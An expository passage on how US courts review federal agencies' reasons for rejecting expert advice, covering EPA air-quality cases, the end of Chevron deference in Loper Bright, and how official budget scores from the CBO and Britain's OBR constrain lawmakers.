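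## Court review of an agency's reasons for rejecting expert advice

A duty to explain has more effect when somebody can reject the explanation. American courts regularly reject explanations from federal agencies. They can cancel a decision or send it back because the agency gave poor reasons for it, even if the judges have no view on whether the decision was right.

### What judges ask of an agency

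The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act covers the departments and regulators that write detailed rules under statutes. It doesn't cover Congress or, as the Supreme Court held in 1992, the president, so courts can't review a president's personal decision to reject advice under the Act.

Agencies must defend a decision with the reasons they gave when they made it. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which concerned a utility company whose managers had bought shares in it during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to treat those shares like everyone else's because it thought judge-made law on managers' duties forbade the purchases. The Supreme Court found that the law did not forbid them, and it refused to consider the commission's argument from its own experience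 of reorganisations because the commission had not relied on that argument at the time. The commission then made the same decision again on the basis of its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The rule gives agencies a strong motive to work out their reasons while their scientists are still involved, but an agency that loses can often make the same decision again with a better explanation.

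The leading case on what counts as an adequate explanation concerned car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, predicting that this would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. According to a case summary by the legal publisher FindLaw, the department's safety agency had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency, by then under President Reagan, decided it could no longer count on a significant benefit and cancelled the rule. Insurance companies sued.

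In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered simply requiring airbags. Five of them also thought it had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. Unlike an ordinary belt, which the occupant must fasten, an automatic belt protects the occupant unless they detach it.

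Under the *State Farm* test, a decision is arbitrary if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or
- made a choice too implausible to reflect a difference of view or its own expertise.

Lawyers call this *hard-look review*. Courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave adequate reasons, not whether it made the right choice. Separate rules govern who decides what a statute means. Hard-look review applies both when an agency makes a rule and when it repeals one. After *State Farm*, the Transportation Department wrote a new rule. A later Justice Department brief describes it as requiring automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1986.

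### The fine-particle standard

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants to a level that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". The agency's head, the administrator, sets the level and may not consider cost. In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, whose seven members review the limits every five years. If the EPA departs from their advice in any important respect, it must explain why. This is a comply-or-explain rule, but anyone with a sufficient stake can ask a court to examine the explanation.

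Fine particles come mainly from burning fuel and can cause heart and lung disease. In 2006 the committee recommended cutting the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14. The EPA kept it at 15. States and health groups challenged that decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most disputes over national regulations.

The committee had pointed to studies that linked short bursts of pollution to illness even in places where the annual average was below 15. The EPA did not dispute the findings but replied that it was "more appropriate" to use such studies for its separate daily limit, which it had tightened. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that this did not explain why the studies had no bearing on the annual limit. The EPA's lawyers offered a further reason in their brief,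 but the court refused to consider it, citing *Chenery*. The court also found that the EPA had been too quick to discount two studies that linked pollution below 15 to weaker lungs in children.

But the D.C. Circuit sided with the EPA on what looked like the most alarming evidence, a risk assessment of deaths in nine cities. It estimated that the agency's limits would leave about 3,700 premature deaths and that an annual limit of 12 might prevent 80% of them. The EPA distrusted the estimate because nobody knew whether particles are harmless below some level, and the court deferred to the agency because it had explained its doubts in detail. The court therefore decided each issue by whether the EPA had fully explained its reasoning, regardless of how many lives were at stake.

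The court sent the limit back to the agency but left it in force, because cancelling it would have removed the protection it did provide. In December 2012 the EPA replaced it with a limit of 12, which was below the level the committee had asked for six years earlier. In the meantime, the limit the committee had thought too weak still applied. When experts want a stricter rule, a court that leaves the existing one in force lets the agency keep the rule it preferred until it is replaced.

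### The ozone standard

The EPA departed further from its advisers on ozone and largely won in court. In 2006 the 23 scientists on the committee's ozone panel unanimously recommended cutting the limit from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. In 2008 the EPA chose 0.075. Mississippi and industry groups thought that limit too strict, while other states and health groups thought it too lax.

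The most direct evidence came from two laboratory studies in which William Adams exposed 30 people to ozone. He tested them at 0.08 and 0.06 parts per million but at no level in between. At the lower level, at most six people lost 10% or more of their lung function. One of the committee's advisers called the number of data points "pitiful". The EPA concluded that harm became increasingly uncertain below 0.075, and that a stricter limit might go further than protecting health required.

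In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld the health limit and explained how the agency must respond to its advisers. If the EPA disagrees with the committee's science, it must give a scientific reason and can't just declare the evidence uncertain. If it accepts the science but wants a different margin of safety, courts will defer to that choice as a policy judgment. The committee had never made clear whether it thought harm was likely at 0.070 or only considered 0.070 a sensible precaution, and the court assumed the latter. The judges wrote that the EPA's explanation would have been unacceptable if the committee had reached a scientific conclusion that harm was likely at that level.

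The EPA did lose on a second ozone limit, which protects crops and other plants. Its advisers wanted this limit to measure exposure over a whole season, because damage to plants accumulates. The EPA instead reused the health limit, arguing that it gave about as much protection as one possible seasonal limit. The court sent the plant limit back to the EPA because the agency never explained why that much protection was enough.

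The distinction between science and policy fits Estlund's objection to expert rule fairly well. Scientists' views get special weight on whether ozone harms people, and an official answerable to the president decides how much risk to accept. But the distinction can put advisers at a disadvantage for being candid about which part of their advice is policy. In its next ozone review, the committee reported that the science supported a range from 0.060 to 0.070 parts per million, then added as policy advice that 0.070 left little margin of safety. The EPA chose 0.070 in 2015, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in 2019.

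An agency can also avoid review by not deciding. In 2011 the EPA was close to replacing the 0.075 limit with a stricter one when President Obama asked it to withdraw the plan, citing the burden on a weak economy. The Clean Air Act would not have let the EPA use that reason to set a limit. Several groups sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case because the withdrawal was not a final decision.

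### Replacing the committee

Because judges give the committee's views so much weight, presidents have a reason to control who sits on it. Agreement with the committee helps an agency's decision survive in court, though the ozone case shows that it isn't strictly necessary. The law firm Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) overstates the point when it repeats an earlier claim by the firm's blogger that agreement is "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for survival.

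On 28 January 2025, the EPA's acting head dismissed all the committee's members in an email about a "reset" (Reilly 2025, *EPA fires science advisers*). The committee was starting work on new ozone advice (Michigan Public 2025). President Biden's EPA had also dismissed the whole committee in 2021, but two of those members got their seats back (The Hill, *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*).

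The seats then stayed empty for more than 13 months. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) lists the seven people appointed in March 2026. The chair, Tony Cox, is a consultant who had led the committee before. Two members work for state regulators in Indiana and Texas, one for the steelmaker Nucor and one for Orion, which makes carbon products. None is an academic researcher, though academics usually fill most of the seats (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). The law reserves one seat for a physician. Joselow (2026) reported that it went to an eye doctor, after lung and heart specialists and others who had studied air pollution had held it for 50 years. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin promised "rigorous, independent, evidence-based" advice, but the Union of Concerned Scientists,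 an advocacy group, suspected that the committee would serve the administration instead. The committee first met in public in July 2026.

By then the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the EPA's latest fine-particle limit. In 2020, under President Trump, the committee had split over whether to keep the limit at 12, and the EPA kept it. Under Biden, a largely new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. States and industry groups sued. After Trump returned to office, the EPA stopped defending the rule and asked the court to cancel it, partly because the agency had ignored the cost.

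In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (June 2026), the judges refused the request and upheld the limit. They relied on the reasons the EPA gave in 2024, which included new studies and the committee's advice. They also noted that one of the two members who had served on both committees had supported a limit of 12 the first time and changed position because of the new evidence. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as an attempt to repeal a rule without following the repeal procedure.

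| Decision | Committee's advice | Old limit | EPA's choice | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 13–14 | 15 | 15 | Sent back, 2009 |
| Ozone, 2008 | 0.060–0.070 | 0.08 | 0.075 | Upheld, 2013 |
| Fine particles, 2020 | Split on keeping 12 | 12 | 12 | No ruling by June 2026 |
| Fine particles, 2024 | Majority 8–10, minority 10–11 | 12 | 9 | Upheld, 2026 |

*Fine particles in micrograms per cubic metre, annual average; ozone in parts per million.*

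The EPA can still weaken the limit by writing a new rule. The same judgment may make that easier, because the court held that the agency may revise a limit between its five-yearly reviews without a "thorough review" of the science. The law firm Bracewell (2026) thinks this could help the current administration. A committee that supported a weaker limit would also help, though the EPA would still have to respond to the evidence in the studies behind the limit of 9. Foley Hoag suggests that judges may come to trust the committee less if each president replaces it. Presidents would then gain less by choosing its members, but scientists would also lose much of the influence they have gained from the agency's duty to explain why it rejects their advice.

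### How hard courts look

The Supreme Court has recently told judges to be more lenient with agencies in some kinds of case. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. A 1970 law requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but doesn't tell them what to decide. The federal rail regulator had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages, and the D.C. Circuit still found that it didn't adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, told courts to defer to an agency's choices about what to study, and how deeply, if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". He added that a flaw in the study doesn't by itself justify cancelling the project.

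In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured vaping liquids argued that the Food and Drug Administration had arbitrarily refused to approve their products because it had changed its requirements after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Agencies may change position if they acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider people who relied on the old position.

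*Seven County* concerned a law that requires only a study, so it may not weaken review under laws like the Clean Air Act, which also limits what the EPA may decide. The court in *Kentucky* applied the *State Farm* test in its usual form. The Supreme Court has not always been lenient. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended a plan to cut pollution that drifts across state lines because the agency had probably failed to answer one objection adequately.

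The test gives judges wide discretion. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court rulings on the EPA and the federal labour board. Judges appointed by Democrats were much more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions as arbitrary than liberal ones, and Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. The force of expert advice may therefore depend on which judges hear the case.

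### Whether review slows agencies down

The main criticism of hard-look review is that agencies that fear losing in court spend years preparing to defend a rule, or give up on making rules altogether. The law professor Thomas McGarity made this argument in 1992 and called the problem "ossification". Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described an example in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). After defeats in court in the 1970s, the car safety agency moved away from writing new standards and towards recalling defective cars. Recalls were easier to defend in court, but Mashaw and Harfst argued that they did less for safety.

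Studies that measured delay across many rules found less of it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2010) examined federal rules from the 1980s to the 2000s and concluded that procedural requirements did not usually stop agencies from acting in reasonable time. In 2012 they looked at four decades of rules from the Interior Department and found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification. William Jordan (2000) followed rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back between 1985 and 1995 for failing hard-look review, and found that agencies usually still achieved their aims. His finding suggests that review is less of a burden on agencies, but also that losing in court seldom forces them to change their policies.

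Richard Pierce (2012) replied that the Interior Department writes many minor rules that nobody would challenge, and that the problem is with important and controversial ones. His argument has some support. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken more than seven years on average to issue a major standard, and experts the Office consulted blamed strict court review, among other things. Decisions to reject expert advice are likely to be controversial, so the average rule is a poor guide to them.

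The clean air cases show that it is hard to attribute a particular delay to the courts. The EPA spent nine years on the review that ended in 2006, although the law allowed five, and it finished only after environmental groups sued over the missed deadline. The challenge to the 2020 decision has waited more than five years because the EPA, under two presidents, kept asking the court to postpone it. Judges may have made the agency more cautious, but they also made it finish the 2006 review.

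Critics also complain that hard-look review rewards long records over good decisions. An agency can lose because it overlooked one study but is unlikely to lose because it discussed 200 irrelevant ones, so its lawyers have a reason to add more. The fine-particle case partly supports this complaint, because the court accepted the EPA's detailed list of doubts as sufficient grounds for rejecting the risk assessment. The case also shows the benefit of review, because the judges found a real gap in the agency's reasoning about children. The studies of delay count rules and years, so they cannot show whether the extra work leads to better rules.

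## Court deference to agency expertise, from Chevron to Loper Bright

Hard-look review tests an agency's reasons. Courts also have to decide what a statute allows the agency to do, and statutes are often unclear. Between 1984 and 2024, when a statute left a point unclear, courts upheld the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. This practice, called *deference*, gave the agency's reading default force until the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

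### The two steps of Chevron

The rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Under the Clean Air Act, companies in polluted areas needed a permit to build or modify a large "stationary source" of pollution. Congress had not made clear whether a source was a whole plant or each boiler and furnace inside it. A company that replaced one large boiler with another that emitted the same amount would need a permit if each boiler counted as a source, but not if the whole plant did, because the plant's total emissions would not rise. The EPA took the stricter view in 1980 and switched to the looser one in 1981, after President Reagan took office, and an environmental group sued.

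The Supreme Court upheld the looser reading without deciding whether it was the better one. It told judges to proceed in two steps:

1. Ask whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If the answer is clear, enforce it, whatever the agency thinks.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, accept the agency's reading as long as it is reasonable.

In *Chevron*, the justices deferred to the EPA partly because the subject was complex and partly because the agency answers to an elected president. Deference therefore went to the agency's politically appointed head, and it didn't help the agency's scientists if the head disagreed with them.

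The Court later explained the rule as a guess about what Congress would want, and Justice Elena Kagan has called it "a default rule". Congress could override an agency's reading with a clearer law, and a new administration could replace it with another reasonable reading. Judges could also avoid the second step by finding the statute clear. Isaiah McKinney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed three years of appeals court decisions. According to *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step*, he found that courts applied the two-step test in 84.5% of cases and reached the second step in 59.2% of those, or about half of all cases.

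From 2001, the Supreme Court generally applied *Chevron* only to statutory interpretations that agencies had adopted through formal procedures, and in 2015 it excluded questions of great economic and political significance. It last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts still had to follow the rule.

### What Loper Bright changed

US regulators can require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. Congress made three groups, including foreign vessels, pay for their observers, but did not say whether boats that fish for Atlantic herring had to. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service made some herring boats pay. It estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and could reduce a vessel's annual returns by as much as 20%. Several family businesses sued. The D.C. Circuit found the law unclear and deferred to the agency.

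Six of the nine justices then overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that even an unclear statute has a best reading, which judges must find for themselves. He wrote of any other reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." The justices left the lower courts to decide who should pay for the observers.

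Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. This approach comes from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), in which workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for nights on call in case of fire. The official who enforced the overtime law had published guidance on waiting time, and the Supreme Court told judges to consult it without treating it as binding. Under this approach, an agency's view has no more legal force than ordinary advice, and its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.

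Congress can also expressly leave a decision to an agency. One law exempts some paid companions of elderly people from wage rules and lets the labor secretary define the terms. Another tells the EPA to regulate power plants if the agency's head finds this "appropriate and necessary". Under *Loper Bright*, judges must decide the limits of that power, but they review the agency's decisions within those limits under the hard-look test.

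Congress can still choose who fills the gaps in a statute, as it could before *Loper Bright* (2024). When Congress doesn't choose, the court's reading now prevails, whereas an agency's reasonable reading used to. This change matters most for old statutes whose drafters expected courts to defer, because a later Congress would have to amend them to restore that deference. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion left in force earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions, including the one in *Chevron* itself.

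### Law, fact and science

The Administrative Procedure Act directs judges to review agencies' factual findings and policy choices more leniently than questions of law, and *Loper Bright* left that rule alone. Kagan gives the example of the Endangered Species Act, which protects "distinct" populations of animals. How much western gray squirrels in Washington State differ genetically from others of their species is a question of fact, so a court would mainly ask whether the agency had adequate evidence. Whether a population that lives apart but has similar genes counts as "distinct" is a question of law, which judges now answer themselves unless they find that Congress left it to the agency. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's fine-particle limit in 2026, it still used the hard-look test for the agency's science.

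Many disputes mix law and fact. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the federal labor board's view that newsboys were "employees", a question that depended on both how they worked and what the word meant. Roberts read such rulings as applying only to decisions tied to particular facts, and noted that the Court of that era often didn't follow them. He also wrote that an agency's reading may be especially informative if it rests on facts within its expertise. Lower courts must now decide how much weight that gives, for example, a toxicologist's understanding of the word "hazardous".

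### Experts or judges

Kagan, who dissented, argued that Congress's instructions sometimes leave questions open. Congress ordered officials to achieve "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, and they had to decide how much aircraft noise this allowed, over how much of the park and for how many hours a day. She doubted that Congress had settled such questions, and preferred to leave them to officials who know the subject and answer to an elected president. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to decide when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein", and she knew few judges who would feel confident deciding that.

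Roberts replied that interpreting statutes is a judge's area of expertise, that the parties explain the technical background in court, and that *Chevron* applied even where the unclear point had little to do with science. The herring case was about who should pay for observers on fishing boats. He particularly objected to agencies deciding how far their own powers extend. Pettit's point about judges in their own cause supports this objection, because an agency has an interest in reading its powers broadly.

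Roberts's claim that every statute has a best meaning is less convincing. "Natural quiet" probably has no best meaning that a judge could state in decibels and hours. Roberts could treat such a phrase as giving the agency a choice, and he and Kagan might then reach the same result. But judges would still decide which vague phrases give agencies that choice.

### How often agencies win

Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covers 1,558 agency readings of statutes that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. Agencies won 71% of the time overall and 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, nearly 25 percentage points more than when it did not. The gap may exaggerate the effect of deference, because judges have some choice about which test to apply. Stiglitz points out in *Deference Realities* (2026) that if judges applied *Chevron*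 only after deciding to accept the agency's reading, agencies would win every *Chevron* case even if the doctrine made no difference.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. Judges accepted the agency's reading in 57% of them, compared with 70% or more in earlier studies of *Chevron* cases. Goodwin and Holm are researchers at the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation.

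| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had upheld the reading | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

*Counts from Goodwin and Holm.*

Agencies did best where judges found that Congress had given them discretion. This suggests that Congress can still protect expert decisions by drafting laws clearly, although judges who already favour an agency's reading may also be more willing to find discretion. Judges considered the *Skidmore* factors, which concern how persuasive an agency's view is, in 15 of the 49 cases in which they looked for the best reading of the law. Agencies won eight of those 15, about the same rate as in the other 34.

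The drop from 70% to 57% comes from comparing studies with different samples. With only 91 cases, chance alone could also move the result by about ten percentage points in either direction.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, agreed that agencies were losing more often and welcomed the change. In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), its lawyer Ryan Mulvey argued that *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers and that judges were now correcting them. Goodwin had called *Loper Bright* "anti-democratic", but Mulvey answered that it forces elected members of Congress to take responsibility for the law instead of leaving it to unelected officials. Win rates can't settle this dispute because they don't show whether the readings that judges rejected were wrong.

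### Why win rates can mislead

A much larger study casts doubt on whether *Chevron* changed many results. Stiglitz used language models to screen about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. Roughly 28,000 involved an agency's reading of a statute, and the models classified whether the agency had won. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60% of cases before the late 1930s, and the rate was about the same from then until *Chevron* and afterwards. Stiglitz also compared periods of five to forty years on either side of 1984, adjusting for changes in the judges and agencies involved, and found no consistent effect.

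He warns that a steady win rate does not prove that deference had no effect, because agencies can respond to deference with bolder readings. In his model, an agency chooses a reading *x* on a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (bold), and each judge rejects anything beyond a personal limit. If the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, the agency wins with probability 1 − *x*. A win is worth *x* to the agency and a loss is worth nothing, so its expected payoff is *x*(1 − *x*). The agency maximises this by choosing *x* = 0.5, and wins half its cases.

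Now suppose that deference makes every judge accept readings up to 0.2 bolder. An agency that stayed at 0.5 would win 70% of its cases, but it does better by choosing 0.6, which maximises *x*(1.2 − *x*), and winning 60%. Deference has made the agency's policies bolder, so its win rate rises by only 10 points instead of 20.

Agencies probably wrote most of the rules counted in the 57% figure while *Chevron* still applied. In the model, an agency that had chosen 0.6 would win only 40% of its cases if deference suddenly ended, and 50% once it lowered its choice to 0.5. Agencies' win rates could therefore rise again over the next few years without judges becoming more lenient.

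Stiglitz suspects that judges' workload matters more than the formal rule, though he has not yet tested this. An appeals judge is a generalist with a few law clerks, so accepting an agency's detailed case is usually easier than refuting it. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion in *Chevron*. The law professor Thomas Merrill thinks Blackmun may have been relieved that he did not have to take the complicated issue any further. Judges who care enough about a case can usually find a way to rule against the agency under either doctrine. If Stiglitz is right, agencies have the real authority that Aghion and Tirole expect advisers to have when a leader is overloaded, and *Loper Bright* will not remove much of it.

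### How often agencies reversed themselves

Roberts also complained that *Chevron* let agencies change their readings as often as they liked, which left people in an "eternal fog of uncertainty". In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (2025), Bressman and Stack looked at regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld at *Chevron*'s second step between 2004 and 2024. Agencies often amended these regulations to correct errors or respond to new facts, but rarely reversed the reading the court had upheld. Some reversals were prominent, such as the Federal Communications Commission's repeated changes of position on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, but Bressman and Stack consider these unrepresentative.

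Bressman and Stack's study leaves out agency readings that no court had reviewed, so it cannot show how often agencies reversed those. But for regulations that had survived a challenge, the evidence contradicts Roberts's account of constant change. They argue that judges could now cause more instability than agencies did by reopening the rulings that upheld those regulations.

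## Official budget estimates that lawmakers and ministers must use

Economists' forecast of what a bill will cost can decide what happens to the bill if the legislature has adopted a rule that depends on the number, even though the economists don't recommend passing or rejecting it. In the US Senate, for example, a bill that adds too much to the deficit may need 60 votes out of 100 to proceed. A rule like this gives power to the forecasters, and also to anyone who can choose their assumptions or substitute a different number.

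### How an estimate can stop a bill

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that Congress created in 1974 to estimate the cost of bills. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation supply the figures on tax revenue. Suppose that a tax credit for childcare costs the government $10 billion a year and expires in December, and a senator proposes to extend it for ten years. The bill goes through these steps:

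1. *Baseline.* The baseline in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* is a forecast of revenue and spending over ten years if tax and spending laws generally stay the same. Under current law the credit ends in December, so the baseline leaves it out after that.
2. *Score.* With the bill, the government would collect $10 billion a year less than in the baseline, so the score is a cost of $100 billion.
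3. *Limit.* Each year the two chambers are supposed to agree on a budget resolution, which sets limits for their committees. Suppose the committee that handles taxes may add at most $30 billion to deficits over the ten years.
4. *Objection.* Any senator can object that the bill exceeds the limit, which is called raising a point of order. Saturno and Lynch (2024), in *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process*, note that the limits have no effect unless a member does this.
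5. *Waiver.* The bill's supporters need three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes, to waive the limit. If they fall short and the presiding officer upholds the objection, the bill goes back to committee.

The score therefore has default force in the Senate. It has much less in the House of Representatives, where a simple majority can waive the same limits and usually does when it sets the terms of debate. The Senate's three-fifths requirement was due to expire in September 2025, but the budget resolution of April 2026 made it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026).

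These rules sometimes block measures that a majority supports. On 30 June 2025, 54 senators voted to allow a tax deduction for home educators' expenses, but the amendment failed because it needed 60 votes to overcome a rule against adding to the deficit (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025).

Most Senate bills already need 60 votes to end debate, so scores matter most for bills that use reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and lets a simple majority pass changes to taxes and spending. These bills must stay within the limits in the budget resolution. Under the Byrd rule, no committee's part of the bill may add to deficits after the period the resolution covers, usually ten years. Senators who want to cut taxes through reconciliation therefore often give the cuts an expiry date.

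### How a new baseline turns a cost into zero

The childcare credit's score would change if the baseline assumed that current policies continue after the law ends them. Suppose the government would collect $5 trillion over the ten years without the credit.

| Billions of dollars over ten years | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue without the bill | 5,000 | 4,900 |
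| Expected revenue with the bill | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Official cost of the bill | 100 | 0 |

The government collects $4,900 billion and families get the same credit in both columns. But with the second baseline, nobody can object to the bill, and the committee can still spend its full $30 billion on other tax cuts.

Either baseline can reasonably be defended. A family that already receives the credit won't feel that an extension has cut its taxes, and the current-policy score reflects that. The law governing the CBO's baseline also makes it assume that many large spending programmes will continue after they expire, but not most expiring tax cuts. Switching between the two baselines is the bigger problem. If Congress first enacts the credit for one year, the score is $10 billion. If it then extends the credit for ten years using current policy, the extension is scored as costing nothing. The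 government loses $110 billion in revenue, but only $10 billion counts against a limit.

### The 2025 tax bill

In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to pass large tax cuts. They kept the official cost within a $1.5 trillion limit partly by making most of the cuts for individuals expire after 2025. In 2025 they wanted to make those cuts permanent. The budget resolution for the new bill allowed the Senate Finance Committee to add another $1.5 trillion to deficits by 2034. It also let the chair of the Senate Budget Committee adjust budget levels for legislation that used a current-policy baseline for taxes, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.Con.Res. 14* (2025) explains.

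The chair, Lindsey Graham, had the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) score the bill against such a baseline. The CBO also scored it in the usual way, and on 29 June it sent the results for the Finance Committee's part to Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee. In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), the CBO reported that the two methods gave opposite results on whether that part would add to deficits, both before 2034 and afterwards.

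| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | CBO's usual baseline | Graham's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part of the bill | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Cuts $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Cuts $0.5 trillion |
| Law as enacted | Adds $3.4 trillion | Cuts $0.4 trillion |

Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives the figures for the whole bill, and the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* gives those for the law. The columns differ by about $3.8 trillion, which is the cost of continuing tax cuts that would otherwise have expired.

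Graham relied on section 312 of the 1974 budget law, which requires senators to use the Budget Committee's estimates when they enforce these limits and doesn't mention the CBO. John Thune, the Republican leader, raised a point of order against his own party's bill so that the presiding officer could reject the objection. According to the Congressional Record for 28 June, the presiding officer ruled that he had to rely on the Budget Committee and would find a violation only if its chairman did. Democrats appealed, but on 30 June the Senate voted 53 to 47 to uphold this ruling, which concerned deficits after 2034. It then upheld a second ruling, on the $1.5 trillion limit, by the same margin. The bill passed the next day by 51 to 50.

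The override rule, which normally protects the CBO's score, also helped Graham by protecting his number. According to Brookings, a think tank, it takes 60 votes to overturn a presiding officer's ruling of this kind.

In the Congressional Record for 30 June, Thune argued that the bill mostly kept existing tax rates and prevented a tax increase of more than $4 trillion. He added that the CBO had underestimated revenue after the 2017 cuts by $1.5 trillion, and that President Obama's officials had used a current-policy baseline when Congress extended earlier tax cuts in 2012. Graham cited Democratic chairs who had changed baselines for a farm bill in 2008 and a preschool programme in 2022. Republicans could also quote the staff of Bernie Sanders, who chaired the committee in 2022, when Democrats were in charge. His staff wrote that year that the chair "makes the call on questions of numbers"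 (Roll Call, 2025).

Merkley had made the opposing case in a speech on 17 June, saying that chairs had used section 312 only to settle narrow technical questions, with bipartisan support and never in reconciliation. One case, over a dairy programme, involved $105 million, and the largest he mentioned involved $2.8 billion. He also said that 2012 was not a precedent, because Congress had measured the cost of that year's bill against current law. The presiding officer confirmed that the Senate had never before used a different baseline to enforce these limits in reconciliation. Some Republicans were also uneasy. Deseret News (2025) reported that Senator Bill Cassidy told Graham, "It is changing the Senate." Cassidy still voted to uphold both rulings.

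Merkley's most damaging point was that the score treated temporary tax breaks inconsistently. It assumed that the bill's new tax breaks would end on schedule, within the ten years, but that the old ones would have continued for ever without the bill. Both assumptions lowered the bill's official cost. Because the 2017 score had also left out costs after the expiry date, the cost of the individual tax cuts after 2025 never counted against any limit.

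The wording of section 312 supports Graham's reading, so the CBO's scores had default force mainly because earlier chairs had chosen to use them. The CBO could still publish its usual estimate of the bill's cost, and newspapers reported it widely, but that estimate no longer triggered the rule.

A second rule depended on the score. Under a 2010 law, the White House budget office keeps running totals of what new laws add to deficits, and a net increase for the year requires automatic spending cuts. Using its usual estimate of $3.4 trillion, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) warned in August that the tax law could trigger these cuts. In November, Congress reset the totals to zero in a government funding law, so no cuts followed (White House, 2026). Congress had avoided such cuts ever since 2010.

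The chair's power over estimates has continued. Aherne and Lynch (2026), in *S.Con.Res. 33*, describe another budget resolution, adopted in April 2026, that allows committees to add up to $140 billion to deficits through reconciliation. It lets the Budget Committee chairs decide whether the resulting bill complies, for the purpose of adjusting budget levels to fit that bill.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

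Until 2010 the Treasury made Britain's official economic forecasts, and the chancellor had the final say over them. A chancellor about to miss a borrowing target could assume slightly faster growth. When George Osborne became chancellor that year, he gave up this power by setting up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Parliament established in law in 2011.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes at least two forecasts a year and judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet its own fiscal targets. It is not allowed to examine the effects of alternative policies. The government adopts the OBR's forecasts as its own and has promised to explain any disagreement to Parliament. Ministers can respond to a bad forecast by changing the policy or the target, since they set the targets themselves.

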